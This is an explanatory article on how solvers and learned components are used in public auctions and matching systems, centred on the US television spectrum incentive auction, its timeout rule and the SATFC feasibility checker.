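# Solvers and learned components inside public auctions and matching systems: how correctness, audit and failure were handled

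## What it means to put a solver inside a public market

Public authorities often have to allocate scarce things, such as radio frequencies, places at a popular school, or contracts to supply electricity tomorrow evening. Some use official judgement, a queue or a lottery, while others write fixed rules and have a computer apply them. Computers applying such rules have determined which American television stations went off the air, what European factories paid for power, and which schools children in Gothenburg attended. The simplest of these systems do little more than sort a list. In others, the rules call for an answer that nobody could work out by hand, so the authority relies on a solver. A solver is software that searches for an answer that meets stated constraints, and often for the best such answer.

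### Rules that turn reports into results

Economists call a set of rules like this a mechanism. Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages to a centre and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' public note on the economics prize he shared, gives this definition. The messages can be bids or a family's ranked list of schools.

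A city has one kiosk licence to sell, and three firms want it. The licence is worth 100 to the first firm, 80 to the second and 50 to the third. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the licence is worth to them, the first firm wins and pays 80, for a gain of 20. If it bid 90 instead, it would still win and pay 80, because its own bid does not set its price. If it bid 70, it would lose the licence and the gain. The second firm could win by bidding 110, but it would then pay 100 for something worth 80 to it. This auction is strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting its value.

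Under many sensible-looking rules, people can gain by misstating what something is worth to them. The Academy's example is a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. They write down prices simultaneously, and if his is higher than hers, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the piano is worth 40 to her and 60 to him. If both write their true values, it sells for 50. Erika does better by writing 50, which raises the sale price to 55, and Peter can similarly gain by writing less than 60. But if she writes 55 and he writes 45, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then even in the best outcome that self-interested bidding can produce, the piano sells only when Peter values it at least 0.25 more than Erika does.

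In a public system, the people who lose from such a rule are often those who list their true preferences. Before 2003, New York's high schools were more likely to admit applicants who ranked them first, so a pupil with an ambitious first choice could do worse than one who put a safer school first, according to *Stable matching* (2012), the Academy's note on a later prize.

School places have no price, and neither do many first jobs in medicine. They can be allocated by matching, in which each side ranks the other and a rule pairs them up. The same note gives an example with three doctors and three hospitals. All the doctors like hospital *a* best, and *a* likes doctor 1 best. If the doctors propose, doctor 1 gets *a*, doctor 2 gets *b* and doctor 3 gets *c*. If the hospitals propose, doctor 2 gets *c* and doctor 3 gets *b*. Both results are stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would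 both prefer each other to their assigned match, but the side that proposes does better. Deferred acceptance, the procedure behind both results, always reaches a stable matching, and whoever writes the rules affects which one by choosing the side that proposes.

### Why some rules need a solver

A clerk could run either of these examples by hand. The task gets harder when the city sells many licences at once and firms can bid on packages ("the station kiosk and the harbour kiosk together, or neither"). The city must accept or reject each bid without selling any licence twice. Thirty bids allow more than a billion combinations of yes and no. Three hundred bids allow a 91-digit number of combinations, more than the number of atoms in the universe.

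The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports that choosing the winners of such an auction is NP-complete, even in fairly simple cases with two bidders making restricted bids. NP-complete problems are a large family of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for any one of them would yield fast methods for all. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare such a problem to a Sudoku, which can take an hour to fill in and seconds to check. Whether a fast general method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still publicly open in late November 2026 after a run of AI proofs of other famous problems. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, and even a proof that one does might not provide a method fast enough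 to use.

*Linear Programming helps solving large multi-unit combinatorial auctions* points out that NP-completeness concerns the worst case and does not mean that real auctions are out of reach. Electricity markets depend on real auctions being solvable. In the United States, independent system operators, which run regional grids, hold an auction every day for the next day's power. They feed the bids into a model that chooses which power stations run to meet demand at the lowest total cost while keeping the system reliable, and the auction sets a price for each hour at each point of the network, as *Strict linear prices in non-convex European day-ahead electricity markets* (2012) describes.

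"Solving" can mean finding an answer that satisfies the constraints, finding the best such answer, or proving that no answer exists. A toy case from Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, shows the difference. Three television stations, N, C and S, stand in a line from north to south, and C interferes with each of the others if they share a channel. With two channels, N and S can share one and C can use the other, so a feasible assignment exists. With only one channel, N and C would have to share it, which proves that no assignment keeps all three on the air. In that case, if the stations are worth 3, 5 and 4 respectively, the best answer is to keep N and S, worth 7 together, and drop C. A method that chose the most valuable station first would keep only C, worth 5, which is feasible but not the best answer.

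*Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, by Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, defines a feasible assignment as a function γ that gives each station *s* a channel γ(*s*) from the set D(*s*) of channels it may use and avoids every forbidden combination. If the list of conflicts contains {(*s*, *c*), (*s′*, *c′*)}, then γ(*s*) = *c* rules out γ(*s′*) = *c′*. A feasibility check determines whether any such γ exists. The search for the best answer gives each station a value *v* and looks for the set of stations with the greatest total value among all sets that have a feasible assignment.

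The three jobs differ greatly in difficulty at full size. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telecoms, bought back television frequencies in 2016 and 2017, it had to consider 2,993 American and Canadian stations and, in one configuration, 29 channels. The number of possible assignments has more than 4,300 digits. A "yes" from the feasibility check is still easy to confirm, because it comes with an assignment that a simple program can compare with the list of conflicts. A "no" comes with no such evidence unless the solver also writes a proof, known as a certificate. Leyton-Brown and colleagues never managed to compute the best answer exactly at national scale, even with weeks on high-performance computer clusters.

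Markets run on a timetable, so their solvers have time limits. A timeout occurs when a solver reaches its limit without an answer. In the FCC's auction, each feasibility check had one minute, and a check that timed out did not determine whether the station fit.

A solver that runs out of time can usually return the best answer it has found, along with an optimality gap, which is a proven upper limit on how far that answer is from the best possible one. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap*, a help page from the maker of a widely used commercial solver, gives the formula: the difference between the proven bound and the value found, divided by the value found. In the three-station case, a solver that had found only "keep C", worth 5, and had proved that nothing could beat 7 would report a gap of (7 − 5)/5, or 40 per cent. If it had found the answer worth 7 but proved only that nothing could beat 8,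 it would report a gap of about 14 per cent, even though its answer was already the best possible. Users rarely insist on a gap of zero, because computers round their numbers and because, as Gurobi warns, each further reduction takes exponentially more effort for less improvement.

A small gap in the total can still make a large difference to one participant, and it can undo strategy-proofness. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction generalises the kiosk auction to many items and complicated constraints. It pays a seller the value its sale adds for everybody else. For a television station, that is V⁰ − V¹, where V⁰ is the best total value the others can reach if the station sells and goes off the air, and V¹ is the best they can reach if it keeps its licence and stays on.

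Suppose the true totals are 1,000 for V⁰ and 990 for V¹, so the station should receive 10. If each of the solver's answers can be up to 1 per cent too low, the computed payment can be anywhere from about 0 to about 20. Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that, with the approximations achievable for the FCC's problem, a station's price could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A station facing errors of that size has no good reason to bid honestly.

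Some of these systems also contain a learned component, a part fitted to data or found by automated search instead of written by hand. The FCC's feasibility checker is an example. Its designers chose which approaches to consider, and a computer cluster then spent weeks searching for the combination that worked best on a large collection of simulated problems. The learned part affected how quickly an answer arrived, and anyone with the list of conflicts could still confirm a "yes". By contrast, a learned forecast of how much spare generating capacity to buy changes the problem that the solver receives, so no check on the solver will reveal a bad forecast.

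### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to a spectrum auction and a school placement: whether the answer was right, who could check it and with what data, and what happened when the system failed or ran late. The evidence for answering them is very different in each case.

A solver can give a correct answer to the problem as coded, but that answer will be wrong in practice if the code misstates the problem lawmakers intended. This is a specification error, and a better solver does not fix it. If the FCC's list of conflicts had omitted one pair of neighbouring stations, every feasibility check could have been correct and the two stations could still have interfered with each other.

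Designers also make the coded problem differ from the intended one on purpose. Measuring how many viewers lose reception under a single national assignment takes days of computer time, so the FCC adopted a simpler test. It treated a station as suffering only minimal interference if no other single station interfered with more than 0.5 per cent of its previous audience. Several neighbours could together exceed that limit, but in simulations the designers found that the combined interference was never much larger, which is decent evidence that the shortcut was harmless. A public body needs this kind of evidence as well as a proof that the solver worked.

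Checking an auction's result takes data as well as skill. Bidders in the FCC's auction could not have verified a result that depended on everyone's bids, because the law kept the bids confidential. The conflicts between stations were public, but the FCC did not release the bids until two years after the auction ended, so a losing bidder could check little at the time. Other markets give a checker access to the data. Some electricity markets, for example, have an independent monitor, a unit that uses the market's data to examine and criticise how the market works.

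A public market needs a fallback, a procedure fixed in advance that replaces the normal result when the system fails or runs late. Without one, officials must improvise a remedy when participants already know who would gain from each option.

### What a public body owes

A private firm whose software allocates badly can lose its customers, whereas a public body usually has legal duties to apply the statute, treat like cases alike and give reasons. The people affected can often appeal or go to court. Saying that the computer found the best solution may be true but still not be an adequate reason, particularly if nobody in the office can explain how the problem given to the solver relates to the statute.

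Many participants also cannot opt out. A school-age child needs a place, and a teacher on the state payroll can ask only one employer for a transfer. Even the FCC's auction, in which nobody had to sell, was only partly voluntary. The Act of Congress that authorised it protected a station's right to interference-free coverage on some channel, not necessarily its existing one, so a broadcaster that refused every offer could still have to change channels.

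The line between public and private is less clear in electricity. Some market operators, including the American independent system operators, are non-profit companies. But they work under rules that a regulator approves, and a generator must accept those rules to sell into the regional auction. For the three questions, they therefore belong with the public bodies.

### Which cases, and the bias in choosing them

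The cases come from spectrum, electricity, school places, teaching posts and public purchasing, and each left enough of a public record for an outsider to follow what happened. This requirement favors failures, because those that reach a court or the press are far better documented than successes. Gothenburg's school placement and Italy's teacher transfers are known in detail largely because people took them to court, while a program that has placed pupils without complaint for fifteen years may have left little beyond a user manual. The number of failures here therefore can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail.

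Accounts of well-documented successes are biased because the people who built a system are usually the ones who write about it. Leyton-Brown and colleagues judge the spectrum auction a success, and they disclose that they were the consulting team that advised the FCC on its design. Their later simulations, in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, are more critical and come with public code. But by then only one auction of this design had taken place, and the FCC had not published the details of its simulator.

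## The US television spectrum auction and its rule for unsolved problems

By 2012 Americans were leaving over-the-air television for cable, satellite and streaming, and phone companies wanted the stations' frequencies, which carry signals far and through walls. But a mobile network needs the same block of frequencies across a wide area, so a buyer would have had to make a deal with every station on the block, and the last ones to agree could have demanded a much higher price. Suppose a carrier would pay 10 for a channel that two stations use, and the stations value it at 3 and 4. Either station can block the deal, so the first can hold out for 10 − 4 = 6 and the second for 10 − 3 = 7. Together they ask for 13, which is more than the carrier would pay, so there is no sale.

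The Middle Class Tax Relief and Job Creation Act of 2012 removed this power by protecting a station's coverage but not its channel. The FCC could move a station that asked too much to another channel and, if it needed room, buy out a different station nearby, so stations on different channels had to compete with each other. The Act also required the sale to pay for itself. The FCC adopted the main rules in 2014, in *Expanding the Economic and Innovation Opportunities of Spectrum Through Incentive Auctions*. It settled the bidding procedures in August 2015 and opened the auction in March 2016.

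### How the auction ran

Ordinary spectrum auctions sell a known quantity. Epstein (2017), who headed the FCC's auction task force, described the central problem in *Remarks of Gary M Epstein, Chair* as designing a sale without knowing how much spectrum broadcasters would give up, where, or at what price. The FCC therefore linked a reverse auction, in which it bought out television stations, to a forward auction, in which it sold the freed frequencies to wireless companies.

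The auction began by making every eligible station an opening offer, and 1,030 stations took part. Software then found channels for the stations that stayed out, using as few channels as it could. This determined the clearing target, the amount of spectrum the auction would try to free. The first target, set before wireless companies had bid, was 126 megahertz (MHz), or 21 television channels, the most that participation allowed.

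Prices then fell in rounds. The FCC gave each station a score, the square root of its audience multiplied by a measure of how much it interfered with others, and scaled the scores so that the highest was one million. A station's offer was its score times a base price that started at $900, so the largest opening offer was $900 million. Each round cut the base price by 5 per cent or $9, whichever was larger. At this pace the base price reaches zero in round 52, and the Benton Institute's *Spectrum Auction* reports that the first stage closed after 52 rounds. Owners of low-power stations with small audiences fought the scoring rule because it lowered their offers. It is still unclear whether the rule saved money. In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (2022), Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues simulated the auction with two models of what stations were worth. Offering less to stations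 with small audiences cut costs under one model and raised them under the other.

In each round, a station could accept or refuse a lower offer. The software then took the stations one at a time. Before processing a station's bid, it ran a feasibility check on whether the station could still have a channel alongside every station that had already left the auction. If the station fitted, its price came down and its bid counted. A station that had refused the new price then exited, so it got no money and kept broadcasting on a guaranteed channel. If the station no longer fitted, it froze. Its price stayed at the last offer it had accepted, and if the auction closed at that target, it gave up its channel for that sum. The auction needed about 75,000 of these checks, according to Milgrom and Segal's *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2019).

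The reverse auction paused when every station had exited or frozen. In the forward auction, wireless companies bid on regional licences at rising prices until demand no longer exceeded supply. If their bids did not raise enough, the FCC lowered the clearing target, which returned some channels to television, and restarted the reverse auction. Some frozen stations now fitted again, so their prices could fall further.

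### Four stages

The first stage of the reverse auction closed on 29 June 2016 at $86,422,558,704. Wireless companies then bid about $23 billion. The Technology Policy Institute's *Don't Be Disappointed by the FCC's Incentive Auction* says some analysts had predicted revenue of $70–80 billion, so the shortfall was far from obvious beforehand. The FCC cut the target to 114 MHz and then to 108 MHz. TV Technology's *Broadcasters Seek $10 Billion for 84 MHZ* reports that broadcasters still wanted $40.3 billion at 108 MHz. Wireless companies bid about $20 billion at that target.

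At 84 MHz the broadcasters' total dropped to about $10 billion. Bids had to cover that amount, up to $1.75 billion for moving stations to new channels, and the cost of running the auction. They also had to reach a benchmark price. Bids met these conditions at $18.2 billion on 18 January 2017, 43 weeks after the auction opened, according to TV Technology's *Final Stage Auction Rule Met at $18.2 Billion*.

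Bidding ended on 30 March. The final accounts are in the FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017). Fifty bidders offered $19.8 billion for 2,776 licences, 175 stations received $10.05 billion, and at least $7.3 billion went towards the federal deficit. Of the 84 MHz, 70 became mobile licences and 14 became buffer zones open to unlicensed devices. Epstein reported that 145 of the winning stations had agreed to go off the air, although 133 of those planned to keep broadcasting by sharing another station's channel. The other 30 took less money and moved to a lower band. Another 957 stations that sold nothing had to change channels.

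### When the minute ran out

Each feasibility check had only a minute because the FCC wanted prices to fall at least twice each working day. If a check timed out, the rules treated the station as if it did not fit, so its price froze.

Of two neighbouring stations, A refuses to go below $60 million and exits, while B would sell for anything above $30 million. A channel is available for B alongside A, so with a perfect checker B's price would fall to $30 million, B would exit, and the public would pay it nothing. But if the check on B times out when its price is $60 million, the price freezes there and B goes off the air with $60 million.

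This mistake breaks no interference rule, because A left the auction only after the software had found a channel for it, and taking B off the air cannot disturb that arrangement. But the public pays $60 million for a station it did not need to buy, and B's viewers lose their station. A timeout costs less if B would have frozen later anyway. For example, if a third station would have taken B's space once the price reached $40 million, the timeout costs only $20 million.

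B gains a great deal from the timeout but cannot cause one by bidding dishonestly, because the software checks whether B fits before it looks at B's bid. If B refuses an offer above $30 million, it gives up money it might have received, and if it accepts one below $30 million, it risks selling at a loss. Milgrom and Segal prove that honest bidding is an obviously dominant strategy, meaning that its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of departing from it. An owner who bids honestly never ends up worse off than by keeping the station, and one who departs from honesty can do no better than that from that point on. An owner can see this knowing only that its price never rises and that it can leave at every cut. It does not have to understand or trust the solver, which mattered because the auction depended on small broadcasters who had never encountered such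 software.

If the FCC had instead treated a timeout as "fits", B's price would have kept falling, and B might have exited with a guarantee of a channel that did not exist. The FCC would then have had to break its promise or accept interference. Under the rule it chose, unsolved problems raised the cost of the reverse auction, which counted in the closing test. Many expensive timeouts could have left the public with less spectrum, but the channel plan would still have been workable.

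Leyton-Brown and colleagues say that the checker was faster on problems that had a solution, so most timeouts fell on stations that really did not fit, and freezing those was correct. They also considered a gentler rule, under which a station whose check timed out would stay in the auction and receive lower offers, but the amount it was due would not fall until the software found it a channel. The designers had rejected this rule because it was harder to explain to bidders. In later simulations by Leyton-Brown and colleagues, which left out the lower television bands, the gentler rule reduced costs and the value of the stations taken off the air by only about 0.5 to 1 per cent. Giving each check an hour would have been impractical, since the first round alone could have taken more than 42 days. With a weaker checker, freezing stations after timeouts would have been much more expensive.

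These are estimates from simulations, and the auction's own records cannot replace them. A frozen station's bids show only that it would accept its last price, not how much less it would have taken. Milgrom and Segal count this as an advantage, partly because it lets the government conceal winners' politically sensitive windfalls. An auditor would see it as a drawback, because the bids that the FCC released in 2019 give only a range, often a wide one, for what most stations were worth. Nobody can use them to work out how much of the $10.05 billion was overpayment.

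### Why the usual alternative could not cope

Economists would normally turn first to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which pays a station V⁰ − V¹, the other stations' highest total value with it off the air minus their highest total value with it on the air. Solver errors in either term are unsafe, because the station gets too little if the solver falls short of the optimum for V⁰ and too much if it falls short for V¹.

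Milgrom and Segal calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1 per cent error in either total changes a payment by 20 times the value of an average station. If the average value is $10 million, the payment changes by $200 million. A station that should receive $15 million would be offered $215 million if the solver fell short on V¹, and would be billed $185 million if it fell short on V⁰. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2018) note in *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* that these errors add up, so the total cost is known only to within twice the number of winners times the error. For 175 winners and an error of $200 million, that is $70 billion, seven times what the FCC actually paid.

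Exact VCG results can be computed for a smaller map. Newman and colleagues compared the two designs in five simulations of 218 stations around New York. The VCG calculation took more than 90 days of processor time on average, and the falling-price auction took less than an hour and a half. The stations it took off the air were worth about 5 per cent more than the minimum possible, but it paid broadcasters 24 per cent less than VCG did.

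The three stations from the earlier example, N, C and S, show how the simpler falling-price auction can be cheaper than VCG. C interferes with both of the others, and there is one channel left. If N is worth 3, S is worth 4 and C is worth 9, both designs keep C on the air and buy out N and S. VCG pays 9 − 4 = 5 for N and 9 − 3 = 6 for S, a total of 11. If C's score is twice that of the others, C leaves the falling-price auction when its offer reaches 9, and N and S freeze at 4.5 each, for a total of 9. VCG is also open to collusion. If the owners of N and S both falsely reported a value of 1, they would receive 8 each. In the falling-price auction, no group of separately owned stations can bid dishonestly in a way that benefits them all.

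The drawback of this simplicity is that the auction sometimes picks the wrong stations. If C is worth 7.5, S leaves first, when S's offer reaches 4 and C's is 8. C's offer then freezes, and the FCC buys out C when it could have bought out two stations worth 7 together.

### Owners with several stations

The argument for honest bidding covers an owner with one station to sell. But the winners also included large station groups, which can use one station to raise the price of another.

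Suppose a city has two channels left for three stations that all interfere with each other, so one must go off the air. An independent station is worth $60 million, and one company owns the other two, worth $30 million and $20 million. If everyone bids honestly, the independent exits at $60 million, the $30 million station exits at $30 million, and the last one freezes and is sold for $30 million. But the company can keep its $30 million station out of the auction. That station takes one channel, the independent takes the other at $60 million, and the remaining station freezes at $60 million. The same station leaves the air, and the public pays twice as much. A perfect solver would not prevent this, since every feasibility check in the example is correct.

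Economists call this strategic supply reduction. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim, Sinkinson and colleagues, 2017) uses simulations to estimate how profitable and risky the tactic would have been in the reverse auction. The researchers argued that the FCC should have restricted which of its stations an owner could enter, though they also noted that the auction "is regarded as a triumph of modern market design". Their work shows that owners had an opportunity to use the tactic, but it doesn't measure how many did. Leyton-Brown and colleagues point out that the study covered regions with at most 8 per cent of the stations in the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band and skipped some feasibility checks to save computing time. Still, the mechanism is simple enough that I would not expect it to disappear in a national simulation.

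### Moving down instead of going off the air

The FCC only needed to clear UHF channels, those numbered 14 and above, but it also let UHF stations take a smaller payment and move to the less desirable very-high-frequency (VHF) channels below. To make room, it offered to buy out VHF stations. Owners therefore had to consider more than the latest offer. A station that had moved to the upper VHF band could not later choose to go off the air, and the few VHF channels could fill up while an owner waited to move. In the released bids, only 52 per cent of attempts to move to the lower VHF band succeeded, and only 13 per cent of attempts to move to the upper one. An owner who expected to be turned away might do better by bidding for a VHF channel before it was the best offer, so honest bidding was no longer obviously best, even for someone with a single station.

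In simulations by Leyton-Brown and colleagues, the reverse auction cost 1.23 times as much without the VHF option under one model of station values and 1.32 times as much under the other. But the simulated owners always took whichever offer looked best at that moment, and the VHF option gave owners a reason to bid differently. The researchers say they know of no more realistic rule that would fit every bidder. The savings are plausible, but they depend on an assumption that nobody has tested against how owners really bid.

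### The cost of starting too high

The most expensive fault found in the simulations came from the auction's initial target, not from the solver. Wireless companies would not pay for that target, and stations made permanent decisions while it was in force.

An example with three stations shows the damage from starting with too few television channels. Station A is worth 60, B 50 and C 40. A and B cannot share a channel, and B and C cannot use the same channel or neighbouring ones. Suppose the FCC first tries to leave television only one channel. A leaves the auction at 60 and stays on the air, which blocks B and freezes its price at 60. C does not conflict with A, so it exits at 40. The wireless companies offer too little, so the FCC gives television a second channel. B still cannot fit, because it would conflict with C on either channel, and the FCC pays 60 for it. If the FCC had started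 with two channels, A would have exited at 60 and B at 50, and C's price would have frozen at 50. The public would have paid 10 less and lost a station worth 40 instead of one worth 50.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues tested the effect of starting too high by simulating national auctions that started at 126, 114, 108 or 84 MHz and all ended at 84. With VHF stations included, the four-stage auctions cost on average 1.50 times as much as the single-stage ones under a model of station values based on cash flows and past station sales, and 1.19 times as much under a model fitted to the released bids. If those ratios applied to the real auction, starting too high accounted for between $1.6 billion and $3.4 billion of its $10.05 billion bill. With UHF stations alone, starting too high added only about 5 to 10 per cent. These are averages, and Leyton-Brown and colleagues also construct a small example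 in which several stages do better than one.

The proposed remedy, early stopping, is to hold the forward auction first at each target and halt the reverse auction as soon as its cost passes what the wireless companies have offered. Fewer stations then exit permanently under a target that cannot succeed. In simulations, both the cost and the value of stations lost came within about 1 per cent of those in an auction that started at the right target. For lack of computing power, though, the simulations covered only UHF stations, where the penalty was small to begin with. They also relied on guesses about what wireless companies would have paid at targets the real auction never reached. It is reasonable to hope that early stopping would remove the much larger penalty that arises when VHF stations are included, but this has not yet been shown.

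The actual figures still strongly support early stopping. After the first round, the FCC already owed frozen stations more than $50 billion, over twice what the wireless companies went on to bid. Early stopping would have ended the first reverse auction there and saved a month. *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, 2017) proposes a version that keeps the two auctions in the same order. The FCC would estimate the most that wireless companies could plausibly pay and stop the reverse auction when its cost reached that figure. The original design ran the two auctions at the same time, but the FCC did not have enough staff for that, so it ran them in turn, reverse auction first.

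## How the spectrum auction's solver was built, checked and valued

Under the FCC's rule for timeouts, a weaker feasibility checker would waste more money but would not produce an unworkable channel plan. The FCC used SATFC, a checker that Kevin Leyton-Brown's research group at the University of British Columbia developed over several years.

### Turning the channel map into a formula

The FCC supplied two data files. One listed the channels each station could use. The other listed the combinations of stations and channels that would cause harmful interference, which FCC engineers had identified by simulating the stations' signals on a grid. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) counts 2,990 American and Canadian stations and 2,575,466 forbidden combinations. Each combination involves two stations on the same channel or on channels one or two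 apart. No combination spans two bands, so software can solve UHF and the two VHF bands separately.

SATFC rewrote the question as a satisfiability (SAT) problem. A SAT problem has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each offering alternatives, such as "A is true or B is false". A solver must find values that make every clause true, or show that none exist. Engineers already used SAT solvers to check circuit designs and find software bugs, so researchers had published many good ones.

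For each station *s* and each channel *c* that it could use, SATFC created a variable x(*s*, *c*), which is true if station *s* broadcasts on channel *c*. It then wrote three kinds of clause:

- Every station has a channel: x(*s*, *c₁*) or x(*s*, *c₂*) or x(*s*, *c₃*), and so on through all the channels it may use.
- No station has two channels: not x(*s*, *c*) or not x(*s*, *c′*).
- No forbidden combination occurs: not x(*s*, *c*) or not x(*s′*, *c′*).

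With two channels, the earlier example of stations N, C and S, in which C interferes with both others, needs six variables and ten clauses. Making x(N, 1), x(S, 1) and x(C, 2) true and the other three variables false satisfies all ten. With one channel, the clauses require x(N, 1) and x(C, 1) to be true and also forbid them from both being true, so no plan exists. With every station included and television keeping the channels up to 36, the formula has 73,187 variables and 2,917,866 clauses.

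SATFC doesn't need the clauses that forbid assigning a station two channels, because a station assigned two workable channels can use either one. Including them changes how long the solver takes but not whether a plan exists. The designers left many choices of this kind to an automated search.

### Shortcuts

Newman and colleagues first tuned two ready-made SAT solvers to the problem, but neither was fast enough for the auction. They made more progress by using the fact that each check adds one station to a group that already has a working channel plan. The new station can usually take a free channel without any other station moving. In simulations, fewer than 3 per cent of UHF problems needed more than this greedy check.

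For the hard problems, SATFC could reuse most of the previous plan. It kept all stations on their existing channels except the new one and its neighbours on the interference map, and looked for a way to fit those few. Success gave it a plan for the whole country, but failure was inconclusive because changing the channel of a more distant station might still make room. It could then free the neighbours' neighbours and try again.

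A 2014 version also ran the reverse test, which deleted every station outside the neighbourhood and checked whether the remaining ones could fit by themselves. If they could not, the full set could not either. Tarnutzer's *Role of Feasibility Checking in the Reverse Auction* (2014), a set of FCC workshop slides, reports that quick tests of these two kinds settled about 85 per cent of UHF problems within ten seconds.

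SATFC could also shrink a problem before solving it. If a station can use six channels and its neighbours can never block more than five of them, it will always fit, so the software can set it aside. Removing such stations often splits the rest into groups with no constraints between them. The solver then needs to work only on the group that contains the new station, because the previous plan still works for the others.

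The solver's most original shortcut was to reuse past answers. The 2,990 stations can form about 10⁹⁰⁰ groups, far too many to solve in advance. Hundreds of simulated auctions produced millions of problems, but the same group almost never appeared in more than one simulation. Newman and colleagues therefore used "containment caching", which applies a stored answer to other groups. If 1,000 stations fit together, any group drawn from them also fits, and the stored plan shows how. Similarly, no group can fit if it includes 40 stations already known not to fit together. One stored answer can therefore settle many later questions. SATFC kept the largest groups found to fit and the smallest found not to fit, because those settle the most.

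### Letting a search choose the design

The designers started with 20 published SAT solvers and kept two, clasp and SATenstein. Clasp is a complete solver, so given enough time it will either find a plan or prove that none exists. SATenstein uses local search, which starts with a plan that breaks some rules and keeps changing it to break fewer. Local search can find a plan quickly but can never prove that none exists. Each solver had at least 90 settings. Together with the shortcuts, the design had 191 adjustable parameters, some of which mattered only if others had particular values. The designers had little idea which combination would work best.

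A program called SMAC searched these designs, a process computer scientists call algorithm configuration. It timed some of them on sample problems and fitted a statistical model to predict how well untried designs would do. It then alternated between designs with good predicted results and designs picked at random, updating the model as it went.

A single design rarely does best on every problem, so a second program, Hydra, built a portfolio of solvers. The solvers in a portfolio all run at the same time on the same problem until one of them finishes. Hydra scored each new solver by how much it improved the portfolio built so far. If a portfolio solves 90 of 100 practice problems, a new solver that handles 88 of those same 90 adds no coverage, but one that handles only 20 problems raises coverage to 96 if 6 of them are among the 10 the portfolio misses. Newman and colleagues ran Hydra for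 eight steps and got eight solvers, one for each core of a standard workstation.

The practice problems came from the FCC, which had simulated the auction to test its design and shared the resulting feasibility checks without identifying details. The simulations covered a narrow range of assumptions about which stations would take part and how they would bid. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions might have produced different kinds of practice problems.

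A search for fast solvers can favor faulty ones, since a faulty solver may return wrong answers very quickly. Only two base solvers were kept, partly because testing more of them for reliability would have taken more work. But the form of the problem protected the FCC better than testing did. Checking the channel plan that came with a "yes" would show whether it was wrong. A wrong "no" is harder to catch without a machine-checkable proof, and one in the store would produce more. But the auction treated a "no" the same way as a timeout, so a wrong one would have left a station frozen at too high a price.

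The learned component therefore could not change what counted as a valid channel plan, but if real bidders had behaved very differently from the simulated ones, more checks would have timed out and the public would have paid more.

### How it performed

Newman and colleagues could not publish the FCC's practice problems, so they wrote their own auction simulator and ran 20 national auctions, with station values drawn from a published model. From these auctions they randomly sampled 10,000 UHF problems that the greedy check could not settle. Within a minute, SATFC found a plan for 9,482 of them and proved that 121 had none, and it timed out on the other 397. It solved 96.03 per cent in total, and 87.73 per cent in less than a second.

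The best of the 20 published SAT solvers, Gnovelty+PCL, solved 79.96 per cent of the problems on its standard settings. Running all 20 side by side raised that only to 81.58 per cent, so SATFC's lead did not come merely from running eight solvers at once. Two leading commercial integer-programming solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, each solved fewer than half. Such solvers look for whole-number values that satisfy a set of linear constraints.

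The comparison is somewhat unfair to integer programming, because Newman and colleagues tested the commercial products without the special techniques that FCC staff had developed but not released. Tarnutzer's slides give an example. If five stations all conflict with one another on a channel, covering every pair takes ten constraints, but a single constraint that allows at most one of the five does the same job and helps the solver more. An earlier paper on SATFC, *Solving the Station Repacking Problem*, reports that integer-programming formulations could not reliably solve national problems, which supports the FCC's choice. Still, the "under half" figure is for the products as sold, and a specialist team would have done better with them.

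### What a better solver was worth

Most checks in an auction are easy, so even a poor checker solves a high share of them. In the national simulations, SATFC solved 99.902 per cent of the problems it was given, the older SAT solver picoSAT solved 99.765 per cent, and the greedy check alone solved 98.031 per cent. Yet auctions using the greedy check cost 3.55 times as much as those using SATFC.

A station is usually not checked again after it fails a check, because the failure freezes its price for the rest of the stage. Suppose an auction has 1,000 stations and makes 20,000 checks. A failure rate of 2 per cent would freeze about 400 stations, some of which would not have fitted anyway. A timeout rate of 0.1 per cent would freeze about 20. Failures early in the auction cost the most, because prices are highest then.

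Replacing SATFC with picoSAT, a free solver, raised the cost of the national auctions by a factor of 1.495 and the value of the stations taken off the air by a factor of 1.427. On the smaller New York map, the two solvers' results differed in only 2 of 20 simulations, and only slightly, so a regional pilot would have made picoSAT look good enough.

In later simulations, Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that auctions using Gnovelty+PCL cost between 1.22 and 1.45 times as much as those using SATFC. SATFC gave the cheaper result in every simulation. The solvers also ranked in the same order on cost as on the 10,000 test problems, which is good evidence that this kind of benchmark measures something that affects public spending.

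The figures 3.55 and 1.22 differ mostly because the studies compared SATFC with different programs. The greedy check is the simplest program that could do the job, and nobody proposed running the auction with it. Gnovelty+PCL was the best ready-made alternative, so comparing SATFC with it gives a more realistic idea of what the FCC gained. The simulations also differed. The 2017 study drew 20 sets of station values from a single model and left out American VHF stations. The later one drew 50 sets for each experiment, used a second model fitted to the real bids, and included 406 VHF stations.

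Both studies compared the solvers only in simulated auctions, which had a single stage and owners who never planned ahead. The 2017 study's dollar figures should not be applied to the real auction. It estimated the extra cost of the greedy check at $5.114 billion, which implies that the SATFC auctions cost only about $2 billion, a fifth of what the FCC actually paid.

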